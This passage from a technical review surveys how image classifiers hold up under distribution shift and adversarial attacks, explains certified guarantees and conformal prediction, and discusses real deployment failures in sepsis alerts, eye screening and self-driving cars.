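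Accuracy gains on noisy images can also be fragile. A noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate on the strongest Gaussian noise when Ford and colleagues added the noise directly. It was only 10% accurate on the published test images, which had the same kind of noise but had then been saved as JPEG files.

### Evidence that robustness carries over

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. Among its CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack also tended to be more accurate on three shifted versions of the data: CIFAR-10-C, a newly collected test set, and images from a different source. These networks also had higher accuracy under attack on the shifted versions. The ranking excludes classifiers that use randomness, so the results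 don't cover randomized smoothing.

Croce and colleagues point out that robust accuracy and standard accuracy often improved together, which could explain much of the first correlation. They also tested how well low confidence could be used to detect images that belong to none of the training classes. This worked less well for most networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks than for ordinary networks, and about as well for networks trained against ℓ2 attacks.

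Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, made a much larger comparison of 706 robust networks under 23 shifts. For most shifts, standard accuracy on familiar data predicted standard accuracy on shifted data with an R² above 0.9, and the same was true of accuracy under attack. But accuracy under attack on familiar CIFAR-10 images had no evident relationship with standard accuracy on shifted ones, and for ImageNet the relationship was weak.

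The networks lost much of their accuracy under shift, even where the loss was predictable. Accuracy under attack fell on average by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 for ImageNet networks. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4% under attack and from 93.2% to 76.0% without an attack. Li and colleagues extended the fitted lines to estimate that a network with perfect robustness on familiar data would reach only 66% accuracy under attack on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. Those estimates depend on the trend continuing far beyond the robustness of any existing network.

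The trend was weak for fog, contrast changes and noise. On ImageNet, ten extra points of robustness on familiar data brought only about one extra point of robustness in fog. Under Gaussian noise, one CIFAR-10 network lost 46 points of robust accuracy, compared with an average loss of 9. Anyone relying on the usual trend would have badly overestimated that network's robustness.

### How both patterns can hold

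RobustBench and OODRobustBench mainly rank robust networks against one another, whereas Taori, Moayeri and Ford, with their respective colleagues, compare robust networks with ordinary ones. A network can rank first among robust networks on both familiar and shifted data and still be less accurate on shifted data than an ordinary network. In Li and colleagues' results, for example, CARD-Deck, a method designed for corrupted images, was 83.5% accurate on shifted CIFAR-10 data, more than seven points above the top-ranked robust network, but only 1% accurate under attack on familiar data.

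The result also depends on the shift. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 ImageNet networks in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. The table shows three architectures: ResNet-50, an older convolutional network; ViT-B, a vision transformer; and ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network. "Pretrained" means the network was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, without adversarial training. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

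| Network and training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.9 | 17.9 | 35.4 | 23.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 66.1 | 9.1 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| ViT-B, ordinary | 75.8 | 13.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 |
| ViT-B, adversarial | 73.4 | 12.7 | 50.7 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B, pretrained | 84.6 | 27.4 | 56.8 | 43.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ordinary | 84.3 | 27.1 | 53.5 | 40.1 |
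| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.1 | 17.7 | 59.4 | 45.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained | 86.6 | 30.6 | 64.2 | 49.9 |

For all three architectures, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ObjectNet and raised it on ImageNet-R. Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and other broad patterns and less on fine texture. This should help on ImageNet-R, where cartoons and paintings keep an object's shape but replace its texture. It would also explain Ford and colleagues' results, because noise and blur damage fine detail, whereas fog and low contrast weaken broad patterns. Relying on shape is less useful on ObjectNet, where unusual viewpoints also change an object's outline.

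For the two architectures that the table lists with both methods, pretraining on more images gave higher accuracy than adversarial training in every column. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also describes pretraining as a promising way to improve accuracy under natural shift, but pretraining alone does not replace robust training where attacks are a concern.

### What newer comparisons add

Most of the networks in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, and both robust training and ordinary pretraining have improved since Taori's group ran its tests. Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on familiar inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary networks. The 30 robust ImageNet networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture, and only one was more accurate, by 0.39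 points. The newest of these robust networks date from 2024.

This gap determines how much effective robustness a network needs before its accuracy on shifted data is a reason to use it. If accuracy on shifted data rises by about one point for each point of accuracy on familiar data, a robust network that starts 8.5 points behind a standard one must beat the trend by about 8.5 points to match it on shifted data. The 6.7 points that Taori and colleagues measured on video would not be enough, but the 22.7 points on ImageNet-R would.

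Larger pretrained models have raised accuracy on corrupted images, though the size of the training set is only part of the reason. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares failure rates on ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone failed on 39.3% of images on average. CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, failed on between 21.7% and 38.4%. A small CLIP model trained on two billion pairs failed on 37.5%, only slightly better than the ResNet-50. The lowest rate came from a larger CLIP model trained on about a billion better-selected pairs, but that model still failed on 40.8% of images at the highest corruption severity.

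A good result at one severity of shift may not hold at the next. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the same shift becomes slightly stronger, and that large pretrained models have this weakness too. For example, a model chosen by testing at a single level of fog could be the wrong choice for slightly thicker fog.

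Engineers can also take a large pretrained network and train it adversarially. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 ways of doing this, using 40 pretrained networks and six datasets. All the training used ℓ∞ attacks, while the tests also included other kinds of attack and 11 common corruptions, such as snow, blur and low contrast. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, despite the popularity of transformers. Networks that were already robust before this training had the advantage only when computing power was limited.

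These tests used artificial changes to images, and the largest networks had about 90 million parameters, which is small by current standards. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested large, adversarially trained versions of pretrained models on natural shifts such as ObjectNet. It is therefore unknown whether pretraining on billions of images removes the reliance on backgrounds that Moayeri and colleagues found in ResNets trained only on ImageNet.

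## Guarantees that address shifted or unfamiliar data directly

The accuracy losses above were measured on particular shifts, and another shift could cause a larger loss. Researchers have also proved guarantees for shifted or unfamiliar data. Two of these guarantees concern whether predictions are correct, which a robustness certificate does not cover, but all of them need further assumptions.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it assumes | Labels required |
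|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy under shift | Accuracy on the new data stays above a limit | The new data lie within a stated average distance of the old | Yes, for the old data |
| Transformation certificate | The answer stays the same under a named change, such as rotation | The change is on the list and within the stated range | No |
| Guaranteed low confidence | Confidence stays below a limit around an unfamiliar input | Any alteration is small | No, but training needs examples of unfamiliar inputs |
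| Conformal prediction | A set of labels contains the true one at a chosen rate | New inputs come from the same source as a labelled sample | Yes |

### Limiting the loss of accuracy

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, proved a lower limit on accuracy after a shift. Their classifier adds random noise to each input once and returns the network's answer for that single noisy copy, without a majority vote. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

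accuracy on new data ≥ accuracy on old data − ψ(ε), where ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, the reverse of Φ⁻¹ in the smoothing formula. ε is a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the old and new data, which is the smallest average distance within a pair that any pairing of old inputs with new ones can achieve.

Suppose the noisy classifier is right on 80% of the old data, σ = 0.5, and the inputs move by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.25. Then ε/2σ = 0.25, Φ(0.25) is about 0.599, and the possible loss in accuracy, ψ, is about 0.197. The accuracy on the new data is therefore at least 60.3%. If the average distance is 0.5, the possible loss rises to 38.3 points and the guaranteed minimum falls to 41.7%.

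The proof starts with one image shifted by a distance d. Adding noise to the original and shifted images produces two overlapping distributions of noisy copies. Where they overlap, the network receives the same copies with the same label, so it is equally accurate. Only the share that doesn't overlap, ψ(d), can reduce accuracy. Because ψ rises more slowly as d grows, the average drop in accuracy over all images cannot exceed ψ evaluated at the average distance.

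Unlike a robustness certificate, this theorem limits the number of wrong answers, but it starts from an accuracy that someone has measured with labels. It also applies only to the data as a whole. Kumar and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that any particular prediction is stable, and the same input can get different answers on different runs because the noise is random.

The theorem assumes that the shift doesn't change labels. It sets the distance between inputs with different labels to infinity, so every new input must pair with an old one of the same class, and the classes must keep their proportions. The shift must also be small in the chosen distance. Brightening CIFAR-10 images by a tenth of the full range moves them an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5. For σ = 0.5, this makes ψ almost exactly 1, so the guaranteed accuracy is zero.

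For natural changes, Kumar and colleagues therefore measured the distance between two pictures by how much a setting, such as hue, must change to turn one into the other. Their classifier rotates the hue of each picture by a random angle. A picture and its hue-shifted version then produce the same distribution of copies, so ψ is zero. On CIFAR-10, this guaranteed an accuracy of 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. For brightness and saturation, accuracy falls by at most ε/a, where a is the range of the random changes. With a = 12, an average shift of one unit lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 points. A one-unit brightness shift adds the picture's average brightness to every pixel and then rescales the result.

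These figures are strong, but they apply only if the new pictures are hue-shifted or brightened versions of the old ones, because the distance between any other pair of pictures is infinite. If a new camera shifts the hue of every picture and adds glare to one in a thousand, the average distance is infinite and the theorem gives no limit. The operator also has to supply ε before the new data arrive. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distances may not suit more complicated shifts, and they leave weather and facial expressions to future work.

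### Certificates for named changes

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certifies individual images against changes such as blur, brightness and rotation. Its method, transformation-specific smoothing, applies randomized smoothing to the parameters of a transformation instead of to the pixels.

To certify against brightness changes, for example, the classifier brightens or darkens each copy of a picture by a random amount instead of adding pixel noise. If the random amounts have standard deviation σ, the winner of the vote stays the same for every brightness change up to the usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.4 and pA = 0.85, the radius is about 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. A brightness change of 0.4 moves a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture an ℓ2 distance of about 155, far more than ordinary smoothing certificates cover.

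The proof works because two brightness changes in a row amount to one larger or smaller change. Rotations of a digital picture do not combine this way, because the program has to estimate new pixel values each time. Rotating by 15° twice gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 30° once. For rotation and scaling, Li, Weber and colleagues test many closely spaced settings and certify each resulting picture with ordinary pixel noise. They prove that any picture produced by a setting between two tested ones lies within the certified radius of one of the tested pictures.

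The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 ImageNet pictures. The undefended network was 74.4% accurate on unaltered pictures. The attacks in the last two columns search for the most damaging setting within the range.

| Change | Smoothed, unaltered | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 72.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
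| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Rotation, up to 30° either way | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, up to 30% either way | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The brightness guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly. For scaling, the undefended network was more accurate than the smoothed one even under attack. An operator who chose the smoothed network would therefore lose 13 points of measured accuracy in exchange for a proof that covers 26% of the pictures.

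These certificates still guarantee only that the prediction stays the same, so a network that misreads a road sign may be certified to give the same wrong answer at every angle up to 30°.

The certificates also don't cover unlisted changes, because each proof relies on a formula for how the change affects the pixels. Even two listed changes need a joint certificate if they can occur together. Certifying rotation and a brightness change of up to 20% together lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet from 30.4% to 26.8%.

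Li, Weber and colleagues could measure accuracy on fog, snow and other corruptions their certificates did not cover, but could not guarantee it. They took networks certified against a combination of blur, brightness, contrast and small shifts of position, and tested them at the highest severity of corruption. Certified training helped to some extent. On CIFAR-10-C, their network was 67.4% accurate, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary one. On ImageNet-C, it was 21.9% accurate, compared with 18.3%, but AugMix, a data augmentation method with no certificates, reached 25.7%.

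### Guaranteed low confidence

A classifier should have low confidence on an input that belongs to none of its classes, so that the system can reject it. Outlier exposure achieves this for many unfamiliar pictures, but an attacker can undo it. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) give the example of a chimpanzee picture shown to a CIFAR-10 network, which has no class for it. The network, trained with outlier exposure, called the picture a dog with only 15% confidence. After an ℓ∞ change of at most 0.01, it was 100% confident. A network trained with their method, GOOD, provably stays below 22.7% confidence for every picture within that distance of the original.

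The proof uses bound propagation, but instead of showing that one class stays ahead throughout the ball, Bitterwolf and colleagues limit how far ahead any class can get. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between scores. With ten classes, if no score can exceed another by more than 1 anywhere in the ball, the confidence cannot exceed

1/(1 + 9e⁻¹) ≈ 23.2%.

Training lowers this limit for outlier pictures drawn from a collection of 50 million. Some of those pictures show CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on them lowers the network's confidence on familiar pictures too. For CIFAR-10, the researchers therefore preferred GOOD80, which enforces the limit around only the easiest 80% of the training outliers, to GOOD100, which enforces it around all of them.

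Interval bounds are too loose for deep networks, which kept GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 90%. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this by splitting the work between two networks in a system called ProoD. An ordinary classifier of any design gives each class a probability. A small certified network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q that the input is familiar. With K classes, ProoD's final probability for a class is

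q × (the classifier's probability) + (1 − q)/K.

The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so the confidence can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. If there are ten classes and interval bounds prove that q stays below 0.2 throughout a ball, the confidence stays below 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 there. This holds even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, so only the discriminator needs a proof. On CIFAR-10, ProoD was 94.99% accurate, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network. Meinke and colleagues also constrained the discriminator's last layer so that q falls towards zero far from the training data, which prevents the growth in confidence that Hein and colleagues had proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

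The table compares three versions of the AUC, which measures how well the classifier's confidence separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. The ordinary AUC uses unaltered pictures. The attacked AUC uses unfamiliar pictures that an attacker has altered to raise the classifier's confidence as far as it can. The guaranteed AUC uses the highest confidence that the proof allows for each unfamiliar picture, so no attack within the radius can push the AUC below it. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for networks trained on house numbers, and 0.01 for the rest.

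| Familiar data and method | Unfamiliar pictures | Standard accuracy | Ordinary AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | House numbers | 90.7% | 97.6 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD80 | House numbers | 90.1% | 94.0 | 41.4 | 38.0 |
| House numbers, GOOD100 | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| MNIST digits, GOOD100 | Letters | 98.7% | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
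| CIFAR-10, ProoD | House numbers | 95.0% | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ProoD | CIFAR-100 | 95.0% | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ProoD | House numbers | 77.2% | 91.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ProoD | Flowers | 97.3% | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 |

The guarantee is excellent for the network trained on house numbers and weak for most of the others. An AUC of 53.3 is barely better than chance, although it is far above the 3.7 that outlier exposure scored under attack. Better proofs would hardly raise ProoD's guaranteed score, because it is already within a point of the score under attack. For the letters, the two scores are 50 points apart, and the true worst case could be anywhere between them.

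An AUC also averages over all thresholds, but a working detector has to use a single threshold. Meinke and colleagues say that no current method gives a useful guarantee on the share of altered unfamiliar pictures that a detector would accept. They add that ProoD needs suitable outliers for training and doesn't by itself make the answers on familiar pictures robust.

These guarantees may also fall short of what an operator wants, because the limit on confidence holds around one particular picture and someone has to compute it for that picture. The proof doesn't ensure that the limit will be low for pictures from a source the researchers haven't tried. If the network is 99% confident that a picture of a letter is a four, the limit around that picture is at least 99%. GOOD and ProoD prove that low confidence is stable, much as an ordinary certificate proves that a class is stable.

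### Smoothing the confidence

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, replaced interval bounds with smoothing, which works for any classifier. They average the network's probabilities over many noisy copies of the input, which prevents the average from changing quickly. Let p be the highest average probability. If p is above one half, they prove that the confidence is at most

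p + √(2/π) × Φ⁻¹(p)

for every input within an ℓ2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.6 the limit is about 0.80. Once p exceeds about 0.66, the formula gives a number above 1, which is no limit at all. The result holds with high probability, and the researchers used 10,000 noisy copies of each picture.

The full system, DISTRO, adds a network that removes noise from the input before ProoD's classifier sees it. On CIFAR-10, it had an ordinary AUC of 98.7, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets. Its guaranteed AUC was 59.5 in the ℓ∞ norm and 89.0 in the ℓ2 norm. ProoD alone scored 98.7, 59.6 and 52.4 on the same three measures.

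Franco, Korth and colleagues caution that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ scores are not directly comparable, so the 89.0 does not establish a large advance. More seriously, the 89.0 is not a worst case. To compute the ℓ2 score, they compared the limit for each unfamiliar picture with the limit for each familiar one, not with the familiar picture's actual confidence. They also gave a score of 0 to every picture with p at or below one half, although they had no limit for those pictures. Since the formula rises with p, it ranks the remaining pictures in the same order as their smoothed confidence before any attack. The 89.0 therefore measures how well smoothed confidence separates unaltered familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and an attack could lower the AUC. The 59.5, from ProoD's discriminator, is a real lower limit.

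### Sets that contain the right label

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. It returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one.

To apply it to the digit reader, an engineer sets aside 99 labelled images not used in training. Each image gets a score of 1 minus the network's confidence in the true digit, so a high score means the network did badly. The engineer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.8, as the threshold. For a new image, the system returns every digit whose score would be 0.8 or less, meaning every digit with at least 20% confidence. If the network gives an image 55% for seven, 35% for one and little for anything else, the system returns "one or seven".

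If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, the set contains the true digit at least 90% of the time. This is because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The guarantee holds for any network, but a bad network has to return larger sets to meet it. A set of all ten digits always contains the true one but gives no information about which it is.

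The 90% is an average over all inputs, so the method could leave out the right label for every example of a class that makes up 8% of the data and still meet the guarantee. The method also can't help with a letter K, since no set of digits contains the right label.

Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) point out in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* that the guarantee may fail when new inputs come from a different distribution. It can also fail under attack, because an attacker alters an input after the engineer has fixed the threshold.

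### Calibrating for small alterations

The quick robustness test that Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed in November 2026 uses conformal risk control, which extends the ranking argument to other kinds of error. Here, the error is approving an answer that an alteration has flipped. To make the limit on the error rate hold under attack, the researchers add noise to each input and use the smoothing bounds to calculate how much an alteration can raise that rate.

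Suppose an operator will tolerate a rate of 5%, the noise has σ = 0.5, and alterations have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.14. The threshold must then keep the rate on unattacked noisy images to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%,

because an attack can raise 2.7% to 5% at most. After a small correction for sample size, a calibration set of 300 images allows no more than seven errors.

With these settings on ImageNet, the quick test approved 56.1% of pictures, while full smoothing certified 70.1%, but the quick test's certification step ran the network once per picture instead of 1,950 times. The unaltered version of a new input has to resemble the calibration images, but the attacked version does not, so the guarantee covers attacks but not a new kind of picture. Like the 90% above, the 5% is an average. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it does not hold for each input, class or subgroup, and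 that the true rate can exceed it for a given calibration set.

The test limits only flipped answers, so an engineer who wants to limit wrong answers has to calibrate with labels, as in the digit example.

### Calibrating for a shift

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the guarantee to new data that differ from the calibration data in two ways. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the result to safe planning, explains that most scores may change by up to ε, and a share ρ of them may change by any amount. Kumar and colleagues' theorem doesn't allow part of the data to change by any amount, so glare in one picture in a thousand was enough to invalidate its guarantee.

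The two numbers have different effects in the digit reader. Suppose ε = 0.1, ρ = 5%, and the engineer still wants 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the true digit 90% of the time. The 5% of scores that can change by any amount may all become misses, so the engineer aims for 95% and takes the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, say 0.85. The other scores can rise by at most 0.1, so the engineer adds 0.1 to get a threshold of 0.95. The system now returns every digit with at least 5% confidence instead of 20%. The sets are larger, but the 90% guarantee holds for every shift within the two limits. If the engineer allows for ε but not ρ, coverage can drop to 85%.

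The method fails when ρ reaches the share of misses the engineer will accept. With a target of 90% and ρ = 10%, the engineer would have to aim for 100%, which no finite threshold achieves. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the general condition for a finite threshold. The method's guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and the paper also strengthens it to hold with high probability for the set actually drawn.

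This method may well be unable to handle large natural shifts. In Alhamoud and colleagues' camera-trap experiment, the standard network's accuracy roughly halved in new places. Unless most of the new mistakes were near misses, either ρ would exceed 10% or ε would have to be so large that the prediction sets contained nearly every label.

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of coverage instead of allowing for the worst case. They derived an upper limit on this loss that separates changes in the inputs from changes in how inputs relate to labels, then reweighted the data and trained the network to lower that limit. On six datasets, this reduced the gap between promised and actual coverage to 3.2%, so a promise of 90% would mean about 87% in practice. The sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. The 3.2% gap is an experimental result and could be larger on another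 dataset.

An operator who wants to use the worst-case guarantee has to justify ε and ρ, which is hard without labels. Both describe changes in the score of the true label, which unlabelled images from a new hospital don't reveal. With 99 labelled images from the new hospital, the operator could calculate a new threshold and would no longer need ε or ρ. The 90% guarantee would then apply to that hospital for as long as its images stayed the same.

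## Records of failure in medical and driving systems

Records of systems in use show which inputs cause trouble when no experimenter has chosen how the data will shift. Two of the four cases below are from medicine and two are from driving. Most had several causes, and an unstable prediction clearly played a part in only one.

| Case | Change in the data | Missing class | Design fault | Human or organisational error |
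|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts in US hospitals | Sicker patients at some hospitals | No | Antibiotic orders as an input | Use without local testing |
| Eye screening in Thailand | Poorly lit photographs | No | None documented | Disrupted clinic routines |
| Tempe crash, 2018 | Pedestrian with a bicycle, away from a crosswalk | No | Lost tracking history, delayed braking | Distracted operator, weak oversight |
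| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Roadworks that the cars did not recognise | Unclear | Wrong priority among hazards | None documented |

### Sepsis alerts at different hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. On a scale where 50 is no better than chance, the model's AUC was 63, much worse than Epic had reported.

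Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was labeled. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise, though he says its analysis was not wrong. The same predictions can therefore have different accuracies under two definitions of sepsis, while a robustness certificate would be identical under both.

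The Epic sepsis model's performance also depends on the patients. In a comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Its AUC in outside tests ranged from 47, slightly worse than chance, to 83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

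This model would be unusually easy to certify because it is a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Suppose a patient's total is 1.2 above the level that triggers an alert, and the vector of weights has length 3. No change to the measurements with an ℓ2 length below 1.2/3 = 0.4 can cancel the alert. Anyone with the weights could compute this exact radius for every patient with one division. A doctor could then check whether a small measurement error could reverse the alert, but certifying the model would not change its AUC of 63.

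Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They suggest the first version performed poorly in part because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert based on those orders may come too late to help.

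| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Threshold score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version had a higher AUC than the first at all four systems, but the results still varied widely. Although each system had tuned the model on its own past patients, the threshold that catches 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. The four systems differed in their patients and hospital routines, whereas in Alhamoud and colleagues' unseen-hospital experiment the images changed.

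The AUC does not cover all sepsis cases, as the last row of the table shows. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases.

Hospitals could find such problems by testing the model on their own patients, but many health systems adopt prediction tools without doing so. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the model's first version.

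### Eye photographs from Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and a program can look for the damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested one such program on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that conditions in the clinics affected the performance of the system, which screens for diabetic retinopathy. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that quality checks in Thailand rejected between 8% and 39% of images, and lists poor lighting, limited internet connections and disrupted routines among the problems.

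The main failure here was giving no answer rather than giving a wrong one. Rejecting a photograph that is too dark to assess is correct, but the patient still needs an examination. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy in a later trial of 7,651 patients, in which specialists checked every image.

Accuracy on gradable photographs can therefore overstate how many patients a system helps. If a system rejects 30% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 66.5% of patients.

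A pixel certificate would not have helped with the rejected photographs, because poor lighting changes most of the pixels at once. Even the brightness certificates of Li, Weber and colleagues can't restore detail the camera didn't record.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was on its second loop of a test route that Uber had mapped in advance, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat.

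The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
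| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It also treated every object labelled "other" as stationary. Even with the right label, it might not have predicted the crossing, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. But if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted the crossing from her movement.

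The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second to guard against false alarms. The car travelled about 19 metres during that delay. By then the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it to slow the car gradually in that situation instead of braking as hard as possible. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

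The operator had been looking towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing cause. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting the woman or to reduce the force of the impact.

This is the case where unstable predictions mattered. If two successive sensor readings get different labels, no valid certificate for the first can cover the second. A system that required a large certified radius might therefore have treated the alternating labels as unreliable. But the car was moving about two metres every tenth of a second, and pixel certificates usually cover much smaller changes than that movement causes.

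A steadier label might not have helped. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" from one reading to the next, the software wrongly predicted that the woman would travel along the neighbouring lane. Longer tracking might have corrected the prediction, and after the crash Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

The label "other" served much the same purpose as an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, since it marked objects that the system could not identify. Such a detector makes a car safer only if the rest of the software responds cautiously to the objects it flags. Uber's software instead predicted that unidentified objects would stay where they were.

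### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes two groups of errors from the following spring. In April, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

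For Phoenix, Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it says they failed to recognise the roadworks (a classification error), gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards (a planning error), or both. The filing doesn't show how many cars made each error, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank. It also doesn't describe the testing that preceded the freeway service, so it is unclear whether these closures differed from those the cars had met before.

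Waymo changed the software in June to recognise roadworks better and give them higher priority. It also improved its advance information about planned closures, which doesn't depend on the cars recognising anything.

The errors returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. As of late November, the company had no permanent fix.

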